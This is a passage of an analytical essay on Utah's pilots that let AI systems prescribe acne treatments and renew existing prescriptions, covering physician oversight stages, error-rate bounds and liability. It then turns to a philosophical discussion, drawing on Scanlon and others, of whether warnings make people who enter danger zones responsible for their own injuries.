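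### How the acne pilot works

Patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and family history, and upload photos of their face in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system analyses the photos and recommends a treatment. Patients then check in weekly, and those who don't improve go to one of the company's clinicians.

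The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples of permitted treatments. The system may not order pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the treatment.

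Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that oversight loosens in stages: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. But Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the middle stage covers roughly 500 patients after the first 100.

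The state describes stricter conditions. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. Nolla can apply to move on only if physicians have agreed with the system in at least 95% of cases and the system has blocked every patient it should have, across hundreds of cases. In the last stage, physicians must check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The accounts are compatible if the patient numbers are only minimums. If they are the only requirements, Nolla could move on after 100 patients even if its physicians had often disagreed with the system.

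### Renewing prescriptions that a clinician wrote

Utah's earlier pilot, with Doctronic, went live in January 2026. Doctronic's AI can only renew, for 30, 60 or 90 days, a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, so the clinician has done the hardest part of the recognition beforehand.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 despite being called a draft, sets out the procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It must refer complicated or contradictory cases to a physician.

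Gizmodo reported that the list had 190 drugs and that each renewal cost $4. The pilot excludes controlled substances, but this exclusion mainly addresses addiction and abuse. The list still includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and glipizide, a diabetes drug that can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The state and Doctronic have since removed the sedative butalbital and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can kill people who have had a heart attack.

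| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnose acne and start treatment | Renew an existing prescription |
| Drugs | A few creams and gels | About 190, some of them high-risk |
| Physician approves each case beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs |
| Physician reviews each case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
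| Physician checks a sample | Weekly, or at least 10% a month | 5–10% a month |

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, physicians would not agree with about 65 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests. The sample was small, and the physicians work with Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent review. Nolla's system would need a higher agreement rate than Doctronic's to meet the state's 95% threshold.

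Most of these disagreements may not have mattered much. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents after about three months, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, although people said they liked the 24-hour service and the choice of languages.

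### What doctors object to

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They promised that in the later stages physicians would first review renewals soon after the AI issued them, and later check a random sample, while the AI would still refer difficult cases. Reviewing every renewal beforehand protects current patients well, but in the later stages a physician might see a mistaken renewal only after it had reached the pharmacy, or not at all.

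The American College of Physicians objected to renewing any prescription without a physician's review at the time of renewal. It argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication from the drug. A diagnosis can go out of date, just like a drone's finding that an area is empty. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's existing health record, which could reveal changes the patient forgets to mention.

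The licensing board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals, and its members took part in developing the Nolla pilot. In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

### Why mild drugs help

A wrong diagnosis can harm patients through the drug they take and the treatment they go without. Limiting the AI to mild drugs reduces the first harm. Tretinoin on a rash that isn't acne may cause redness and peeling, but the patient can stop using it. Americans have been able to buy adapalene, a related gel, without a prescription since 2016, so this risk is not entirely new.

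Reviewing prescriptions afterwards is also more reasonable when the list contains only mild drugs. A mistaken prescription for a cream has usually done little damage if a physician catches it a week later, but a week may be too long for someone bleeding on apixaban. Refusing to renew apixaban is also dangerous, because stopping it suddenly can lead to a stroke. Nolla's system can refer almost any doubtful case, much as a factory robot can stop for a trolley, but Doctronic's has no equally safe default.

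Even the creams carry some risk. Doctors usually avoid tretinoin in pregnancy, and a photo of a face cannot show whether someone is pregnant, so the system presumably relies on the patient's answer. Clindamycin used on its own encourages resistant bacteria, which can spread to people who have never used the app.

### What the system still has to recognise

The list of permitted drugs cannot prevent a missed or delayed diagnosis. A basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, can look like a pimple that won't heal. If the system treats it as acne, the cream may be harmless, but the patient may stop worrying about the spot. The system has to detect a range of signs to refer patients when it should.

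| Sign | Why an acne cream may not be enough |
|---|---|
| A spot that bleeds, grows or doesn't heal | It could be skin cancer |
| Flushing, or a rash around the mouth | It could be a condition that tretinoin irritates |
| Irregular periods or new facial hair | A hormone disorder could be causing the acne |
| Spots that appeared after starting a medicine | The medicine could be the cause |
| Sudden, painful sores with fever | This rare form of acne needs urgent care |

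Some of these signs are visible in a photo, while others come up only if the system asks about them. Nolla therefore has to recognize far more than the few conditions it treats. Athletech News reports that the company trained its technology on more than a million skin cases across 1,600 conditions, and that the technology flagged thousands of suspicious lesions in Norway. That count doesn't show how many cancers it missed or how many of the flagged lesions were harmless. Most Norwegians are also fair-skinned, so the system's record there is weak evidence of how well it works for patients with darker skin.

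The weekly check-ins should shorten some delays. But acne creams often take two or three months to work, so seeing no improvement in the first few weeks is only weak evidence of a wrong diagnosis. Nolla's system may benefit someone who would otherwise have ignored a suspicious spot, but someone who would have shown it to a dermatologist may be worse off.

The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients. I doubt this fully works. Nolla charges $4.99 a month and offers patients a free video consultation with a physician at any time. Doctronic charges $39 for such a visit, and at that price one consultation would cost Nolla nearly eight months of a patient's subscription fees. Liability for missed diagnoses gives the company a reason to refer more patients, but it pays only if somebody discovers the mistake and makes a claim.

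### What 100 or 500 patients can show

If the system makes a serious error with probability p for each patient, the chance of seeing no serious errors among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Patients with no serious error | Upper bound | Equivalent per 10,000 patients |
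|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic, original first stage) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, original first two stages) | 0.24% | 24 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower. One serious error among the first 100 patients would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

The calculation assumes that one patient's result does not affect another's, that later patients resemble the early ones, and that the company does not change the software. It also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits for 100 and 500 patients double to 6% and 1.2%. Reviewers may see only the photos and answers that the system received, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for months. After dozens of correct prescriptions, reviewers may start approving them without looking carefully,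 as users of AI agents do.

Rare conditions can also go untested. If one applicant in 1,000 has a skin cancer that looks like acne, there is a 61% chance that a group of 500 patients includes no such case, and a system that could not detect cancer would then have no missed cases on its record.

An average can also hide a group that does badly. If only 20 of the 500 patients have dark skin, a clean record leaves an upper bound of about 14% for them. Utah partly addressed this problem in the Doctronic pilot by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. If the original 250 patients had included only ten on blood thinners, the upper bound for those drugs would have been about 26%. The new requirement reduces that bound to 1.2%, provided the drugs in a group carry similar risks.

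Nolla could learn more about rare conditions by testing the system on known cases before patients use it. If the system missed none of 300 confirmed skin cancers, the upper bound on its miss rate for them would be 1%. Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance, but gave no error rate and did not say how many involved conditions that resemble acne.

Sampling in the last stage is a weak way to catch rare errors. A random 10% sample has a 10% chance of including a particular bad prescription, and a 65% chance of including at least one of ten such prescriptions. Physicians could improve those odds by also reviewing cases where the system's confidence was low.

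The calculation would have to be redone if Nolla widened its limits. Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and flu. Lowering the minimum age would be commercially attractive because acne is most common in adolescents and young adults (Krol, 2026, *Acne vulgaris*). The company is also exploring birth control. Some contraceptive pills raise the risk of blood clots, so a good record with creams would be little guide to the danger of a mistake with those pills.

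### Liability and complaints

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for medical harm from the AI. Patients can still sue, and companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure. Each prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician.

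The physician's name on an AI renewal guarantees less than a patient might think. In the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if they had no direct contact with the patient. This protects them from being blamed for software they may not control, as Uber's safety driver was in Tempe. But it is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance that physicians' licensing standards are "untouched". Doctronic also agreed to cover claims against the state, so officials who loosen oversight too early risk embarrassment more than financial loss.

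Before Doctronic's AI handles a renewal, it must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and how to complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge this and can ask for a physician at any point. The agreement does not require Doctronic to tell patients how often physicians disagree with the AI.

The AI office takes general complaints, the licensing division handles complaints about practitioners, and the consumer protection division deals with deceptive business practices. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of. For acne and similar pilots, a company must report a severe injury within 24 hours, and physicians must then resume approving every case in advance. This is a good rule because it restores oversight after an injury without anyone having to argue for it.

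### Patients who can say no

Nolla's patients choose to sign up and can leave at any time. They can instead see a doctor, buy an acne treatment at a pharmacy or leave their acne untreated. The farmers of the Song Ve Valley could avoid the free-fire zone only by abandoning their land, and families in Gaza have ended up on the dangerous side of a line that moved past their tents. Misdiagnosing an acne patient also counts as a mistake, whereas soldiers could count a farmer they shot in a free-fire zone as a dead enemy.

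Some patients still have fewer good alternatives than others. Doctronic's proposal cites a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of all but five Utah counties, and some rural counties have no primary care doctors. Someone who has run out of blood-pressure pills and lives hours from a clinic is much less free to refuse an AI renewal than someone in Salt Lake City with a regular doctor. For that person, a free video call with a physician is a more useful safeguard than another disclosure, provided the physician can renew the prescription.

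## Whether a warning makes entrants responsible for their own risk

Before Doctronic's AI renews a prescription in Utah, the patient has to acknowledge a notice about it. Factories put up signs, carmakers print warnings in manuals, and armies drop leaflets. Whoever runs the hazard, here called the operator, can then argue as follows:

1. The operator warned people about the danger.
2. They could have stayed out.
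3. So anyone who went in accepted the risk.
4. So the operator owes them less than it owes other people.

The claim that a warning makes entrants responsible for their own risk is fairly convincing when applied to someone who climbs into a quarry for fun, but much less so when applied to a farmer whose field is inside the zone.

### Moving hazardous waste

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tests the argument on an example that he introduced in his 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, and revised in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Town officials have to move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near some houses to keep it from seeping into the water supply. They fence off the old and new sites, put up large signs, wet the material down, and carry it in covered trucks when few people are about. Some chemicals will still escape and could damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people,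 so the officials also tell everybody to stay indoors.

Scanlon imagines four residents who take no notice, for different reasons:

- A man never hears about the danger, despite mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks, and goes for his usual walk.
- A woman hears the warnings, gets curious, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence.
- Another woman has an outdoor project she cares about. She considers her age and health, and decides that the work is worth the risk.
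- A man hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by.

Most people would say that the curious woman has only herself to blame. Scanlon calls the idea behind this reaction the Forfeiture View, according to which people who knowingly pass up a safe option give up their right to complain about the result. This idea connects the argument's third step to its fourth. Scanlon finds it appealing but rejects it.

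Scanlon's own account, which he calls the value of choice, starts from the reasons people have for wanting a warning. Nobody wants an opportunity to breathe in the chemicals, so a warning is valuable here only because it makes injury less likely. The fence and the covered trucks do that too, so the warning is one protection among several. If together these protections gave a person a good enough chance to avoid harm, the officials have "done enough", and the person cannot complain even if they made no deliberate choice.

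The case of the forgetful man distinguishes the two views. He never decided to take the risk, so he did not knowingly give anything up, yet he seems as responsible as the curious woman. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, gives a more ordinary case. A gym that is closing tells its members to empty their lockers by 1 April. One member means to collect his shoes but forgets. The owners may give the shoes away because he had the choice to collect them, even though he never decided to leave them.

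A deliberate choice may also not be enough to make someone responsible for the risk. Scanlon's example in the book is a fourteen-year-old who signs a long-term contract without adult advice. Some fourteen-year-olds would choose wisely, but so many would not that it would be wrong to hold them to such contracts.

On Scanlon's account, the third step adds little to the argument, because whether the operator owes an entrant less depends mostly on what the operator did before anyone reached the fence.

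### Which warning should the officials choose?

Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* turns the example into a choice between policies. Walker is the man who may miss the warning, and Curious is the woman whom an ordinary warning would attract to the site. The officials know from experience that there will be one person like each of them, but they don't know who those people will be.

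| Policy | Walker | Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone: a standard warning that reaches the whole town | Stays in | Goes to look, and gets severe lung damage |
| Vivid Warning: a more persuasive warning that reaches fewer people | Never hears it, and gets severe lung damage | Stays in |
| Low Emissions: a cover over the site, with a warning that misses some people | Never hears it, and coughs for a week | Stays in, as there is nothing to see |

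Of the first two policies, most people would choose the one that protects Walker, because Curious could have avoided the harm. Voorhoeve argues that Scanlon cannot explain this preference. If a warning is valuable only as protection, it was worth nothing to Curious, because it drew her to the site. Scanlon replies that warnings are good for people in general, and that officials need not consider each person's quirks. But officials often know how a population responds to a type of warning. Governments put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, for example, because written warnings work less well.

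The third policy raises a problem for the Forfeiture View. On that view, Curious would have no right to complain about her ruined lungs under Inform Everyone, while Walker could complain about his cough under Low Emissions. The view therefore supports Inform Everyone, which Voorhoeve considers a mistake. He proposes judging people's opportunities by what they could achieve and by how likely they are to choose badly. On his account, a strong temptation to do something disastrous makes an opportunity worse, even for an informed adult.

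Low Emissions also suggests that, past a certain point, operators should spend money on making mistakes less harmful rather than on printing more leaflets. Slowing down a robot, for example, protects people who missed the sign as well as those who ignored it.

Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, takes the criticism of Scanlon further by comparing warnings to vaccines. If a vaccine works for 95% of people and nobody can know who the other 5% are, officials can truthfully tell everyone that it reduced their risk. But if officials know in advance which 5% it will fail, vaccinating those people does nothing to protect them. She argues that many warnings are like this, because we can often predict who will ignore them. For Curious, the warning is like a vaccine with a fatal side effect, because it leads to the harm instead of merely failing to prevent it.

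There are real examples of such people. In 2010, Australian broadcasters warned that a tsunami from Chile would reach Sydney. Hundreds of people went to the beach to wait for it, and some swam towards it. Many of them had probably heard the warning, though perhaps not all.

The vaccine comparison applies more strongly to people who have good reasons to stay. An army that drops leaflets on a valley can predict that some residents cannot read, some cannot walk far, and some will not leave their family's graves, so it cannot claim that warning those people protected them.

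### Giving actual choice more weight

Other philosophers think that choosing a risk weakens a person's claims regardless of how much protection the choice provided. Hyams (2019), in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, reviews their attempts to keep this view from being too harsh. He discusses a woman who lives where earthquakes are rare and does not make a costly move to somewhere they are even rarer. If an earthquake destroys her house, it seems wrong to tell her that she chose the risk.

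Many of these writers therefore add that the person must have had a reasonable alternative. Olsaretti (2008) defends a related condition in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, that people are responsible for a choice only if it was voluntary, and that it was not voluntary if they made it because they had no acceptable alternative. She judges acceptability by an objective standard of well-being, so a camp without food would be unacceptable for anyone, but a decent new home would be acceptable even if a villager stubbornly refused it.

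Hyams argues that nobody has properly justified the requirement of a reasonable alternative. He borrows an example from Richard Arneson in which someone goes to a picnic determined not to take an umbrella. If it rains, it seems irrelevant that there was no umbrella to take. Similarly, an army might say that a farmer in the Song Ve Valley would have stayed even if the refugee camps had been comfortable.

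That may be true of some farmers, but the army could not know which ones without offering them somewhere better. It might owe less to a farmer who would certainly have refused, but that does not excuse its failure to make the offer. Scanlon's account also explains why alternatives matter, since a warning does little to protect people who have nowhere else to go.

### Four people at the boundary

The argument gives different results for different entrants.

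| Entrant | Warned? | Could have stayed out? | Accepted the risk? | Owed less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never heard the warning | No | Only by luck | No | Only if reaching more people would have cost far too much |
| Cannot afford to stay away | Yes | Not at a bearable cost | Only as the lesser evil | No |
| Enters to rescue someone | Yes | Yes, by abandoning them | Yes, for someone else's sake | No |
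| Merely curious | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not medical help |

Scanlon thinks that even a person who never heard the warning may have no complaint, because there is a limit to the effort that anyone must make to protect others. But the officials' excuse then depends on how hard it would have been to do more, not on anything about him, so it is only as strong as the effort they made. The Israeli army could not use this excuse in 2009, when its leaflets gave a smaller distance from the fence than the one soldiers were enforcing.

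A farmer who enters a restricted area to save a harvest has understood the warning, but she has accepted the risk only in the sense that she prefers it to hunger. Scanlon makes a similar point about poverty, arguing that a choice does little for people whose circumstances make them very unlikely to take the option that avoids harm. A choice can even leave someone worse off. Scanlon's example is the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, whom a guard forces to decide which of her children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had decided, because then the result would not seem to express her preference. Villagers who had to choose between their land and a camp faced a milder form of this problem, since soldiers could take their staying as a sign of loyalty to the enemy.

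A **rescuer**, such as a father who runs into a minefield after his child, accepts the danger more deliberately than anyone else in the table. It would be absurd to give him the weakest claim of the four for that reason, so deliberate acceptance can't be what matters. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo reached a similar conclusion in 1921, in the case of a man who was injured while looking for a cousin who had fallen from a train. Cardozo wrote that "danger invites rescue", and a railway that negligently endangers a passenger can owe damages to the rescuer too. Operators should expect rescuers wherever they expect victims. If the warning does keep rescuers out, the injured may have to get out without help, like the man in Gaza who left on a donkey cart because an ambulance crew would not enter the zone.

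Hyams agrees with critics that a rule that people are never responsible for harm from an innocent choice, which Hyams attributes to Nir Eyal, is too broad. The rule might cover the farmer and the father, and it would presumably also cover Scanlon's woman with the outdoor project, who did nothing wrong but could easily have waited a day.

The argument mostly works for people who enter merely out of curiosity. But Stemplowska points out that having no complaint about being injured is different from having no claim to help afterwards, so an entrant with nobody else to blame may still be entitled to medical care.

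### Being hurt and being shot

No official in the waste example decides to hurt Curious, and this matters even on the Forfeiture View. Voorhoeve notes that defenders of the view would presumably let people complain if there was no good reason for the harm to follow from their choice. There is a good reason in the waste example, because nobody can move the waste without releasing some of the chemicals. When a soldier shoots a farmer for crossing a line, the harm follows only because someone gave an order. Announcing the order does not justify it, just as a sign saying that trespassers will be shot does not entitle a homeowner to shoot them.

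A soldier may have a good reason to fire at a person who is threatening somebody, but crossing a line is not in itself a threat. The law of war still requires attackers to verify their targets after they give a warning.

The same reasoning limits what a warning can excuse when the harm is accidental. Suppose an official sees Curious climbing the fence while the diggers are running. She has ignored every warning, but he should still stop the diggers if he can. The warning helps to excuse only harm that he can no longer prevent. Likewise, it does not excuse a soldier who has a farmer in his sights and shoots, because he could prevent the harm simply by holding his fire.

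Nobody decides to injure the particular child who steps on a mine, and nobody can stop it from exploding once she does. But the army chose a device designed to injure whoever sets it off, so the army needs a stronger justification than officials whose work releases a dangerous chemical as a side effect.

### The moral crumple zone

Warnings also affect who gets the blame afterwards. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone", which critics have applied to Uber's safety driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

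Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the staff had to infer it from the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The staff had made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

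Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was partly because the public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Whoever was nearest an accident is therefore most at risk of being blamed in the first days after it, as was the case after Elaine Herzberg's death.

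People outside the system can also absorb the blame. Elish mentions early tests of Google's self-driving cars, when other drivers kept hitting them from behind and got the blame for nearly all the crashes. She suspects the cars' cautious driving may have surprised people, though she has no direct evidence. Waymo's more recent record on rear-end collisions suggests the problem has shrunk.

Someone who enters a danger zone is even easier to blame when the operator can point to a warning sign. After the 1984 death at the die-casting plant, investigators stressed the victim's own behaviour. Whatever warnings the victim had heard, the employer had not done enough by Scanlon's standard, because it could have closed the gaps in the fence.

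If warnings shift the cost of harm to entrants as well as the blame, they create moral hazard in the strict sense. Suppose ten people will wander into a quarry over the years and suffer $100,000 of harm each, and nine of them will have read the sign. A $300,000 fence would keep them all out and prevent $1 million of harm. An owner who must compensate everyone will build it, but one who owes nothing to people who read the sign would pay only $100,000 in compensation, and so saves $200,000 by not building the fence.

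### When a boundary has to hold

Defenders of exclusion zones can reply that nobody could do anything dangerous if boundaries did not shift some responsibility to the people who cross them. If the officials had to guarantee the safety of everyone who climbed the fence, they might leave the waste where it was, and it would poison the water of people who had no choice. Stemplowska adds that a town in a poor, war-torn country might be right to move the waste even if it could afford neither a fence nor a warning.

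This is a good reason to let the work go ahead, but it does not mean the operator owes injured people nothing. A town can move its waste and also pay to treat the people injured in the process. Factories still run dangerous machines even though workers' compensation covers the injuries.

Some entrants may exploit such generosity. Stemplowska would hold people responsible when they take risks with no regard for the costs to others, as when someone climbs the fence counting on a free rescue. That seems fair, but she admits it can be hard to tell what attitude a person had. This standard would rarely apply to a farmer or a rescuer.

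Operators can also enforce a boundary with locks, guards, fines or arrests. Soldiers may object, sometimes rightly, that making an arrest exposes them to attack. That objection rests on the threat an entrant might pose, which would be the same if the entrant had never seen a warning.

### Conditions for a fair warning

A warning can shift responsibility for an accidental injury to the person who entered if the operator meets five conditions:

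1. **It has a good reason to run the hazard there, and has already taken other reasonable precautions.** A sign does not make up for a missing fence that the operator could easily afford.
2. **The warning reaches nearly everyone in a form they can understand, and says where and when the danger exists.** If the boundary moves, people need a new warning and time to leave.
3. **People can stay out at a cost they can bear.** If they cannot, the operator has to reduce that cost, for example by paying for a lost harvest or providing decent housing.
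4. **Most people who get the warning are likely to heed it.** The operator should record who enters and why. If the same kind of person keeps coming in, it needs a different safeguard.
5. **It stops if it learns that someone is inside, whenever it safely can.** The warning covers only harm that it could not reasonably prevent at that point.

Even then, the operator owes the injured person help, and a rescuer keeps a full claim. No warning makes it permissible to shoot someone merely for being inside. The operator should have to prove that it met the conditions, because it holds the maps and records, and the person who entered may be dead.
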